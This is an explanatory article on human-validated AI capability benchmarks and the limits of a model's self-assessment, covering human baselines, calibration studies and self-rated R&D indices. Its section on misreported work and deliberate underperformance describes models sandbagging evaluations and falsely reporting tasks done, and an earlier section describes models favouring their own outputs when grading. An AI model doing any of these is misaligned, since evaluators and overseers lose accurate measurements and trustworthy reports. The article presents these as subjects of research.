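# Human-validated capability benchmarks for AI systems, and why a model's self-assessment is not enough

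## What a claim of human-level capability asserts

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators give to an AI system to find out what it can do. The systems are mostly large language models and agents. Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce text of their own. Agents are language models with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Benchmarks cover mathematics, medicine, programming, social judgement and many other areas. Benchmark results are the usual evidence when a developer, a researcher or a newspaper calls a system "human-level" at something.

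*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses "human-level" to mean that a system matches or exceeds human accuracy on a task. It distinguishes this from "human-like", which means that a system resembles people in its errors, its uncertainty and the spread of its answers. A pocket calculator, for example, is far above human level at long division but not at all human-like. Because a claim of human-level capability compares a system with people, it requires measuring both on the same tasks.

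### A score of 80%

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 questions about drug interactions and announces that it scored 80%. Each question is an *item*. The developer marks the responses against an *answer key*, the list of answers that count as correct, and the *score* is the share of items where the response matches the key. The developer mainly wants to know the model's *capability*, which is what the model can do under stated conditions, as distinct from what it did on one occasion or claims it can do.

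A reader might first check whether the answer key is correct. If the key is wrong on 10 of 100 items, a pharmacist who answers every item correctly scores 90%, and a model that gives the key's wrong answers can score higher.

A claim of human-level capability also depends on which people took the test. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same items, and the *reference population* is the group that the word "human" stands for in the comparison. If thirty hospital pharmacists take the test, their results are a baseline, and the reference population is hospital pharmacists, provided the developer chose the thirty sensibly. Thirty of the developer's own engineers would also give a baseline, but presumably a much lower one, and patients should not rely on a model that is "human-level" only by that standard.

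The comparison also depends on the test conditions. Perhaps the pharmacists had an afternoon and reference books, and the model had neither. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, want people and systems to have the same instructions, response format and access to outside tools. In their example, a memory test about historical events becomes a test of search ability once the system can search the internet. Some conditions cannot be matched. In the mathematics benchmark *Soohak* (2026), the human teams had a time limit and the models had a limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and there is no agreed way to convert one limit into the other. People taking an exam also normally haven't seen the questions, but a model may have, because benchmark questions circulate online and end up in training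 data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) likens this to a student who, in some cases, received the complete question set beforehand.

A score of 80% is an exact description of how the model did on these 100 items, but only an estimate of how it would do on drug-interaction questions in general. If the items are a random draw from such questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. An average score of 85% for a group of pharmacists would fall within that interval. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends going beyond this formula, with statistical models that estimate the difficulty of the items together with the ability of the systems. Its analysts tried the method on 22 language models and three well-known benchmarks, and found that in many cases it described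 the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

### Three jobs for people

People can do three jobs in a benchmark. They can validate the answer key by checking that the items are clear and the listed answers are correct. They can take the test themselves to provide human scores for comparison. They can also grade work that has no single right answer, such as a letter that explains a drug interaction to a worried patient. A benchmark can use people for one of these jobs without the others, and when its description mentions experts, it is often unclear which job they did.

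Experts wrote the questions and checked the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, drew the questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. A question went to review only if several leading models failed to answer it correctly. More than 70,000 logged attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which reviewers with graduate degrees then checked in two rounds. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later revision of the exam, records what is correct, what has changed and what remains uncertain in each item. Phan and colleagues used a model, o3-mini, to grade responses by comparing them with the key.

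The paper's main text gives no score for any group of people who sat the exam, so as far as it shows, nobody compared the models' results with human results. The paper nevertheless describes a significant gap between the models and expert-level performance, and says that high accuracy "would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions".

One can defend this, since every question had an author who knew the answer, so human knowledge as a whole covers the exam. But that combines the knowledge of nearly a thousand specialists, each on their own question, with the solution already worked out. We can't infer from it what a chemist would score on chemistry questions that other chemists wrote. Contributors also had to discard questions that the models of the day could answer, but there was no corresponding rule for questions that other experts could not answer. Phan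 and colleagues acknowledge that the models' low scores are partly by design. Later models were not part of that filter, so their scores are easier to interpret, but there is still no human score to compare them with.

Others have filled the gap with their own figures and descriptions. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on a scientific reasoning method, puts human experts' average accuracy on the exam above 90%, a figure that does not appear in the main text of Phan and colleagues' paper. In a Texas A&M news story (2026), a contributor named Nguyen calls the exam "one of the clearest assessments of the gap between AI and human intelligence".

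A benchmark's human scores can also come from the wrong people. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) tests whether models can reason about physical tasks that a robot might carry out. Ten experts each answered 120 of its 1,200 items, so every item has exactly one human answer. All ten belonged to the pool that had developed the tasks and the rubrics (the marking schemes for open-ended answers). The paper describes the result as the performance of experts who know the framework and warns against treating it as an independent human ceiling.

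Some benchmarks have answer keys that many people disagree with. Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine published benchmarks on topics such as irony, moral permissibility and other people's beliefs, and recruited 117 participants online to answer them. On average, participants agreed with the key 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions but only 45% on judging whether a remark is supportive, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the disagreement may come from the method, since participants moved sliders from 0 to 100, whereas the original benchmarks offer a choice of answers. Still, a model that scores 95% on such a benchmark has probably not answered as most people would. These questions often have no correct answer beyond people's judgement, so the same human responses have to serve as both the answer key and the human baseline.

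### Which humans

In the drug-question example, a developer who has done everything properly might find that a representative sample of adults averages 45%, practising pharmacists average 92%, and the best pharmacist in the group gets 99%. The model's 80% is then far above the average adult, clearly below the average pharmacist, and further below the best one. The developer could describe the first comparison in a press release as "better than humans" without printing a false number.

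Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They would rate a system by the percentage of that sample it outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, including memory and reasoning. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in it. Requiring a system to score at or above the best person would be a somewhat stronger test, but they point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

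Their sample suits tests of general faculties, but it would represent a profession poorly. Pharmacists make up well under 1% of adults, so a model could beat 99% of the sample on drug interactions and still do worse than a pharmacist.

*Soohak* concludes that no single expert profile can characterise its full set of problems, which range from olympiad puzzles to research mathematics. It therefore tested five teams, with backgrounds from olympiad medals to published research, on 79 of the problems. Only one of the models tested, Gemini-3-Pro, exceeded the teams' combined coverage. That bar is demanding but odd, because it pools the successes of five separate teams. Passing it shows that a model did better than all the teams combined, but a claim that the model is better than a research mathematician needs the score of the relevant team.

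Even a correct rank among the right people can mislead. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of difficult programming problems with contest-style ratings, the model o4-mini-high earned a rating that put it in the top 11.8% of humans. It reached a performance level of 1600 or more on 32.5% of the problems, while people in the same rating band averaged 56.2%. It reached 2400 or more on 5.0% of the problems, slightly above their 4.0%. The rating formula rewards high results and does not penalise low ones, so it favours an entrant whose work is occasionally excellent and frequently poor. The model's rate of reaching 1600 was closer to that of contestants rated between 1600 and 1700, several hundred points below its official rating.

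### Why the comparison matters now

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for describing tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities in the model reports that developers publish. Under this standard, a developer that uses a human baseline should state the number of participants, their qualifications, how it recruited them and what resources they could use. If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why a human comparison would not be appropriate or feasible.

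A developer might find that its model does worse than specialists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and decide that ordinary safeguards are enough. If the specialists had helped write the questions, their score was too high, and those safeguards may not be enough. If the developer had instead tested first-year students and called them specialists, the human score would have been too low and the result too alarming.

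Outside safety work, Phan and colleagues offer their exam as a common reference point for scientists and policymakers. Companies and public bodies also consult benchmark results when deciding which systems to buy. But NIST's January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

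### Asking the model instead

Recruiting pharmacists is slow and expensive, while asking the model how good it is costs almost nothing. *Self-assessment* means any judgement a model makes about its own ability, its chance of success or its finished work.

Self-assessment takes several forms. A model can rate its abilities in general terms. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), researchers described a task to models and asked them to rate their skill at it; *Beyond Confidence* (2026) extends such ratings to the effort a task demands. A model can also estimate its chance of success before attempting a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked a model for the probability that it would solve a programming problem and had it attempt the problem separately. *Blind Spots* (2026) did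 much the same for agents that had not yet taken any action. After a task, a model can give its confidence in its answer, as Phan and colleagues required on a scale from 0% to 100% for every exam question. It can also grade its own work by deciding whether a finished program or essay meets the requirements.

Before a task, the model has only the description to judge from. Afterwards it also has its own attempt, so it may be accurate in one kind of judgement but not another. None of these judgements includes a human result. If the model in the drug example forecasts a score of 80% and then scores 80%, its forecast was perfect, but comparing it with pharmacists still requires them to take the test. Forecasts are usually less accurate than that, and every model that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its own success.

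## What a model's account of its own ability can and cannot show

In three experiments, Barkan and colleagues measured how much models overestimate their own ability. The simplest used 1,140 Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed a model each task, told it not to solve the problem yet, and asked how likely it was to write a correct program in one attempt. They also warned it that failing a task after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". In a separate session, the model attempted the task, and automatic tests checked whether its program worked.

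The models were from the Llama (Meta), GPT (OpenAI) and Claude (Anthropic) families. Some of them can use hidden reasoning before they reply, so they could have solved the task first and then "predicted" the result. The researchers switched this reasoning off to prevent that.

### Overconfidence and AUROC

A model can overestimate its overall success rate. It can also fail to predict which tasks it will solve. These faults are independent, so researchers measure them separately.

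*Overconfidence* is the average predicted success rate minus the actual success rate. If pᵢ is the predicted probability for task i, and yᵢ is 1 when the model solves the task and 0 when it doesn't, then over N tasks

overconfidence = (p₁ + … + p_N)/N − (y₁ + … + y_N)/N.

*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well the estimates separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed task, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

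Suppose a model estimates its chance of solving each of five tasks, then attempts them. It solves the three it had rated at 90%, 80% and 60%, and fails the two it had rated at 70% and 50%. Its average estimate was 70% and its success rate was 60%, so its overconfidence is 10 percentage points. Each solved task can be paired with each failed one, which makes six pairs. The solved task has the higher estimate in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

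Adding 10 points to every estimate doubles the overconfidence to 20 points but leaves AUROC at 0.83, because the estimates stay in the same order. Subtracting 10 points from the original estimates removes the overconfidence, also without changing AUROC. A model that gave all five tasks 60% would have no overconfidence either, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its estimates would be useless for choosing between tasks.

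Every model was overconfident on BigCodeBench, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their estimates were somewhat informative. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell and AUROC tended to rise as general capability increased. But most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, and those two families showed no trend. A model that is better at programming is therefore not reliably better at predicting which programs it can write.

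### When a wrong prediction has a price

In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor who receives nine job offers in a row. Each job was a BigCodeBench task that paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one, and the model could decline. It could see all earlier offers, decisions and results. Barkan and colleagues drew the jobs from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and they used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable jobs. Accepting every job would break even on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

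GPT 4.1 hardly changed its predictions or its acceptance rate over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers by the fifth, which is the right proportion, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious but no better at telling jobs it could do from jobs it couldn't. GPT 4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models also earned considerably more with experience. But every model still predicted success on more than half of the jobs, even after a series of offers in which it could do only half.

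The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. If a job earns $1 for success and loses $1 for failure, a risk-neutral contractor should accept it whenever the chance of success p is above 50%, since the expected payoff is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 dollars. If a model estimates its chance at 70% when it is really 40%, it will calculate an expected gain of 40 cents on a job with an expected loss of 20 cents. The models were somewhat more cautious than this rule, but their poor results came mainly from inaccurate estimates.

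This experiment is a limited test of self-knowledge because all the models had solved the same tasks and failed the same ones. A model could have made money with a good general sense of which programming tasks are hard for language models, without any information about itself in particular.

### Confidence during a long task

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a fault in an existing software project. The agents could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file, and after each call the researchers asked the agent for the probability that it would eventually succeed. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, and this time left hidden reasoning on for some of them.

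Most models' predictions did not improve as they learned more about the task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT 4o, the weakest model at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call for only four of the ten models. The Sonnet models' estimates rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first raised AUROC. Their estimates then rose gradually on tasks they would fail, and AUROC dropped below its starting value. Models that used hidden reasoning did no better than the others, and some did worse.

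Measured overconfidence also depends on whether a task's tests are correct. If they reject a program that works, a model that gave the program a 90% chance of working looks overconfident even though its estimate was reasonable. But faulty tests can't easily explain why confidence grew during the task, since the same tests applied throughout.

Barkan and colleagues had no human baseline for their predictions, because paying programmers to attempt such long tasks would have been very expensive. They point to an experiment by Cash and colleagues, who asked people and models to judge their own answers about trivia and hand-drawn pictures. The models usually separated their right answers from their wrong ones as well as people did, or better, which suggests that poor self-assessment is not unique to machines.

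The most recent models in these experiments were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly, and their figures may not hold for later models.

### Asking about effort

One possible remedy is to ask the model better questions. *Beyond Confidence* had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales: confidence, effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals. The models included versions of GPT 5.2, Gemini 3.0 and DeepSeek V3.2, and were slightly newer than those Barkan and colleagues used.

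Confidence was seldom the best predictor of failure. High reported effort was usually a better one, and reported ability also did well. On the harder tasks, the best scale's AUROC exceeded that of confidence alone by an average of 6.7 percentage points for proprietary models and 8.9 points for open ones. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because they compare the best of seven scales, chosen after seeing the results, with a single fixed one. But effort was also less overoptimistic than confidence, and it added information when the researchers combined the two in a statistical model.

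The most useful self-assessment question depends on the task. Effort ratings best predicted performance on items that required several steps of reasoning, while confidence or ability ratings did so on items that only required recalling a fact. Effort is probably less informative for recall because a model can retrieve a wrong date as easily as a right one. The three scales for feelings and goals predicted very little.

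### Training a model to assess itself

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, instead tried training models to assess their own ability. Before attempting a question, a model had to choose between solving it and delegating it to a stronger system. To determine the right choice, the researchers had the model attempt each question five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded. A multiple-choice science question required at least three successes, since a model can get one right by guessing.

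The study compared two forms of training on six small open models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct choice, sometimes with a written reason. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reason and choice, and receives a reward when the choice is correct. The main measure was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the two choices, so a model can't do well by always attempting the question.

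Reinforcement learning raised the macro F1 of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. On average across the six models, reinforcement learning left problem-solving ability intact. But after fine-tuning on bare labels, the models kept on average only 34% of their mathematics performance and 20% of their science performance.

The skill carried over to other subjects to some extent. Yang and colleagues tested two models on 722 Python problems before and after training them only on mathematics or science. Before training, both models chose "solve" over "delegate" for every problem, although the smaller one solved only 56% of them. This gave the smaller model an F1 of about 0.72 for "solve" and 0 for "delegate", which average to the reported macro F1 of 0.36. After training on mathematics, its macro F1 rose to 0.64. Transfer was weaker elsewhere, and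 Qwen3-4B scored only 0.51 on science questions after training on mathematics.

These gains are real, but the definition of "can solve" is generous. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵), so many mathematics questions that it usually gets wrong count as solvable. The largest model, Qwen3-14B, has 14 billion parameters, which makes it far smaller than the systems that companies describe as human-level. It also gained less from the training than the smaller Qwen models did, so the same method may not give the same result on a frontier model.

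### The missing comparison

Better questions and training could presumably improve self-assessment until it was perfect. Even then, as in the drug example, the developer would need people to take the test.

Suppose a model predicts that it will get 80 items right on a test of 100. It gets 55, and a group of qualified people who take the same test average 70. The model overestimated its score by 25 points (80 − 55) and scored 15 points below the human average (70 − 55). The second figure does not depend on the model's prediction.

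Now suppose the developer trains the model until it is perfectly calibrated, so that it solves 60% of the items it gives a 60% chance of solving, 90% of those it gives 90%, and so on. The model predicts a score of 55 and gets 55. The developer still cannot work out that people averaged 70. If the same people had averaged 40, the model would have been 15 points ahead of them instead of 15 behind, but its predictions and results would have been exactly the same, so the developer could not distinguish the two cases by any analysis of those data.

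A developer can also ask the model to predict the people's score, much as researchers have asked models how long tasks take people, but checking that prediction requires testing people. If the model has read published human results for a well-known exam, it may repeat them correctly. The evidence is then the published results, and the developer should cite those. No such results exist for new items or for a group of people that nobody has tested.

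If a model could forecast its own score accurately enough, that could save the cost of running it on the test, which is usually the cheap part of a human-validated benchmark. The argument for testing people doesn't depend on models being dishonest or bad at self-assessment, so better calibration doesn't weaken it.

There are also reasons to doubt self-assessment as a measure of the model's own 55, and the evidence for them is more mixed.

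### When one error produces the answer and the judgement

A model that has learned from faulty text that two drugs are safe together will repeat the error when asked about them. If a developer asks it to check its answer, it draws on the same training and may well confirm the mistake. A pharmacist checking the answer could make the same mistake, but would draw on different training and on experience with patients.

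The Sonnet models' behaviour on SWE-bench Verified fits this explanation. An agent that misdiagnoses a fault early can take a series of sensible steps towards the wrong repair, and each completed step looks like progress. Barkan and colleagues also cite two groups who found that many models are more overconfident after answering than before. One would expect them to be less overconfident afterwards if checking the attempt exposed the error. None of these experiments traced an individual error from the answer to the judgement, so the explanation remains an inference.

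Some evidence does support self-assessment. Several Sonnet models separated successes from failures much better when the researchers asked them to reflect on a submitted repair. Yang and colleagues also got useful signals from an untrained Qwen3-4B by having it answer a mathematics question five times and measuring how far the answers agreed. This method reached a macro F1 of 0.78, close to the 0.80 from reinforcement learning, whereas the untrained model reached at most 0.57 when it judged from the question alone. Many of the model's errors must therefore vary from one attempt to the next. Repetition exposes those errors, but it would not expose a false belief about a drug if the model repeated it in all five answers.

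### How training changes what a model reports

A model's statements about its ability are outputs like any other, and training can change them separately from the ability. For example, after Yang and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, its reports about its programming ability improved a great deal, but its programming hardly changed. It chose to attempt 83% of the Python problems instead of all of them, and the share it solved went from 56% to 58%.

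Training can also make a model's self-assessments look more accurate while its ability declines. As Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on bare labels in science, its choices increasingly matched the labels from before training, but it was losing the ability those labels described. By the end, it retained about a fifth of its original performance. Someone who compared its self-assessments only with what they knew of the old model would have found them quite accurate.

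Yang and colleagues dealt with this by testing each model again after training and comparing its choices with its new results. This was the right precaution, but it meant they could trust the self-assessment only once they had the test results. Commercial developers also train their models to adopt a suitable tone. If one developer rewards modesty and another rewards decisiveness, their models could describe the same abilities differently.

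### Evidence for some self-knowledge

Models can have some information about themselves, but a model could also predict its success by recognising which questions are difficult. Predicting its own results better than this general knowledge allows would be evidence that it has information specific to itself.

Yang and colleagues compared the Qwen model whose self-assessment they were testing with an unrelated model called OLMoE. They sampled 32 solutions from each model for every Python problem. They then measured how closely the Qwen model's decisions followed its own success rate, after removing whatever OLMoE's success rate could account for. The correlations were between 0.22 and 0.32. When they instead removed the effect of the Qwen model's own success rate, its decisions had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's results.

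The decisions therefore contained some information specific to the model that made them. They also scored about 0.05 to 0.06 higher in macro F1 than a rule that delegated the same number of problems, choosing those on which OLMoE did worst. But the correlations are modest, and OLMoE is a small model from another family. A model much closer to Qwen in training and ability would have been a harder test, because its successes would have better predicted which problems are difficult for Qwen.

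Binder, Chua and colleagues used a stricter comparison in *Looking Inward* (2025). They trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical questions, and a second model to predict the first one's responses from examples of its behaviour. The first model predicted its own responses better than the second did, which suggests it had access to something beyond the examples. The advantage appeared on simple tasks, such as predicting a feature of a short answer, but the researchers could not reproduce it on more complex ones.

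*Beyond Confidence* also reports that larger models gave lower effort ratings than smaller ones on the same tasks, as one would expect if the ratings reflected the model as well as the task. Effort, ability and confidence ratings also largely remained useful after the researchers accounted for an outside rating of each task's difficulty. The researchers treat this evidence as preliminary, because a model could have learned to associate certain kinds of question with certain ratings without monitoring anything.

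So far the evidence supports a limited kind of self-knowledge that helps in predicting individual results.

### Models that grade their own output

Models also judge finished work, and they may favour their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had language models score news summaries written by several models and by people. The models tended to give their own summaries higher scores than human judges thought they deserved. When the researchers trained the models to recognise their own writing, this preference grew as recognition improved. The study used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the size of the effect may have changed.

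When a model grades its own work against people's, favouritism would distort the result in a way that ordinary overconfidence doesn't. Adding five points to every essay leaves the ranking unchanged, but a model that adds them only to its own essay can overtake people who wrote better ones. Hiding the writers' names may not help, since the model can respond to the style. A model should therefore not be the only judge of a comparison that includes its own work.

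### An index that a developer's own model rates

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index applies model ratings to the whole company to measure how much of its AI research and development its model Claude carries out. Anthropic introduced the index in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and placed the work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement.

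By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, which is level AL4, means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work. Mint also reports that Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

Anthropic calls the index a prototype and notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If Claude tends to overstate its contribution, the 26% is too high. If it does so to the same degree every month, the increase from less than 1% may still be real, but a change of rating model between February and August could also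 produce an apparent increase.

Even if the ratings were accurate, Claude's share of tasks would depend on which other tasks the company does. Suppose Claude leads 10 of a company's 100 tasks, and the company then adds 20 that it considers worthwhile only because Claude can do them cheaply. Claude now leads 30 of 120 tasks, so its share has risen from 10% to 25%, although people still do the same 90 tasks. The index is evidence of how the company organises its work. It doesn't show that Claude would outperform a researcher on the tasks it leads, because it doesn't compare them on the same task under the same conditions.

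Outside evaluators can provide part of what a self-assessment lacks. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi's commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wide range for this figure, roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

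METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more independent than an index that Claude rates, but readers can check only some of it. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment also concerns the speed of development at one company. Several quite different levels of ability could produce a doubling of that speed, so a doubling doesn't show whether Claude can do a given piece of research as well as a person.

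### People misjudge their work as well

Users' opinions would not be a safe replacement for the model's own ratings either. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each task. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed they had saved about 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with the tools than without them.

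METR's early 2026 update suggested that newer tools speed programmers up, but METR did not consider its estimate reliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, so they held back the tasks where they thought it would help most, and some declined to take part. The slowdown in the original trial is therefore a poor guide to current tools. The programmers' misjudgement in that trial is harder to dismiss, because they were experts who had just done the work and were wrong about whether they had gained or lost time.

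This matters for staff surveys at AI companies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which comments on the evidence for one of Anthropic's risk reports, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents researchers' views alongside counts of agent use, code changes and experiments, which at least lets readers compare the views with other data.

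A human baseline has to consist of people's results on the tasks, because people's judgements can be wrong. If a developer asks pharmacists whether the model is better than they are, their opinions could be as wrong as the programmers' were. Human misjudgement does not make a model's self-assessment any more trustworthy.

### Misreported work and deliberate underperformance

Everything so far assumes that the model's report is a fair attempt at the question, even if it is inaccurate. But an agent may also report that it has finished a task when it has not, or do worse on a test than it could. Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. Van der Weij and colleagues, cited by Barkan and colleagues, showed that language models can strategically underperform on evaluations when instructed or trained to do so. Those experiments don't show how often models do this without instructions.

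Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence would make a model bad at sandbagging. Suppose the model with 80 predicted and 55 actual successes tries to score exactly 50. It deliberately fails 30 of the 80 items it predicts it can solve and tries to solve the other 50. If its 55 actual successes are spread evenly over those 80 items, it solves only about 34 of the 50, a score low enough that it might arouse suspicion. This protection disappears as self-assessment improves, so better calibration could make safety testing less reliable.

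Misreporting is harder to study because a false statement that a repair works may be an ordinary mistake. On SWE-bench Verified, the models' confidence in their submitted repairs was too high on average, which alone would produce many false reports of success. The distinction hardly matters to a developer who wants to know whether the work is done, and running the tests catches both kinds of false report.

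Sandbagging, by contrast, lowers the measured score too. If a model deliberately scores 34, a developer comparing it with a human baseline would wrongly conclude that people are well ahead. Asking the model whether it did its best would not help, because the answer would come from the system under suspicion.

### What self-assessment is good for

Self-assessment can be very useful for the many practical decisions that require only better-than-chance estimates. One is routing, where a small, cheap model passes difficult questions to a larger one. Yang and colleagues tried this on mathematics with Qwen3-4B, which got 69% right on its own, and a much larger Qwen model, which got 86%. The pair got 80% right when the small model decided which questions to pass on, compared with 72% when the same number were passed on at random. Routing doesn't use human results, so the lack of them is not a limitation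 here.

A model can also use its self-assessment to decide when to decline a question. This may avoid some errors, which is useful in the many settings where a wrong answer is worse than none. *Beyond Confidence* tested six models on its harder tasks. It first made them answer everything, then let them decline, and then also told them to consider their confidence, the effort required and their ability before deciding.

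| Model | Accuracy when answering everything | Accuracy on answered items, free to decline | Accuracy on answered items, after considering all three | Quality of abstention (F1), after considering all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 0.426 |
| Claude | 28.2% | 32.2% | 41.5% | 0.579 |
| DeepSeek | 38.2% | 44.4% | 53.4% | 0.479 |
| Gemini | 52.4% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 0.05 |
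| Qwen 30B (reasoning) | 27.7% | 29.0% | 29.3% | 0.184 |
| Llama 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 0.184 |

The F1 score in the last column rises when a model declines questions it would have got wrong, and falls when it declines questions it would have got right. The extra questions raised the scores of Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, but barely raised Gemini's. Gemini's ratings did help predict which of its answers would be wrong, but it rarely used them to decide when to decline. With such a model, a developer would do better to collect the ratings and set the threshold for declining in separate software. Even the best result in the table leaves nearly half of the answered items wrong, so answers still need checking where errors are dangerous, even if the model can abstain.

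Self-assessment can also help people decide what to check. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 draft answers about drug interactions and a pharmacist with time to review 200. If the model's AUROC is above 0.5, reviewing the 200 lowest-confidence answers will generally find more errors than reviewing 200 at random. Overconfidence does no harm here, because only the order of the answers matters. Errors that the model's self-assessment missed will be among the high-confidence answers, so the pharmacist should still check a random sample of those.

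## Defining the capability and choosing the tasks

A developer who has decided to test people and a model on the same items still has to choose the items. This looks easy in the drug example, because most people agree on what a drug interaction is. It is much harder for "reasoning", which could mean proving a theorem, finding the flaw in an argument or working out why a patient feels dizzy. If the developer doesn't define the term, readers will interpret the score using their own definitions.

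### From a word to a set of items

Before anyone writes a task, Ying and colleagues want the designer to state what the capability is and is not, split it into parts, and list the behaviour that would show each part. Their example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. Many AI benchmarks test it only with versions of the Sally-Anne test, in which one character moves an object while another is away, and the test-taker has to say where the absent character will look for it. Psychologists use the test to find out when children begin to understand false beliefs. Ying and colleagues cite a review that counted 220 tasks and measures of theory of mind, so a model that passes the Sally-Anne test has shown at most a small part of the capability.

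Suppose our developer wants to test "reasoning about drug interactions". A usable definition might require the model to take a patient's medicines and medical history, decide whether a combination is dangerous, explain why, judge how serious it is for this patient, and suggest an alternative. This excludes simply recalling that two drugs appear together on a warning list. For judging seriousness, the developer could specify that the answer should change when the patient's kidneys are failing and stay the same when only the patient's name changes.

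The items are then a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Questions in an existing exam were chosen for another purpose, so they may not represent that set. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that scores on such problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Our developer would do better to list the range of cases first (common and rare drugs, children and elderly patients, two medicines and ten) and draw questions at random within each group.

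The developer should choose the question formats with the same care, because a model can do well on multiple-choice questions without being good at pharmacy. The developer could test each of the four parts in three formats: multiple choice, short answers and written advice. With 25 items for each combination, the test would have 300 in total. If the model gets 85% on multiple choice and 50% on written advice in all four parts, the overall score depends heavily on the mix of formats, so the developer should report a separate score for each format.

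### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the capability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things they could not observe directly, such as personality. A test can lack construct validity even if its answer key is flawless. For example, if all of our developer's questions come with a leaflet that states the interaction, the score measures reading.

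Bean and colleagues conducted the main recent review of construct validity in language-model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search, screening by GPT-4o mini and a manual check reduced these to 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. 29 experts then coded the papers against a fixed list of questions.

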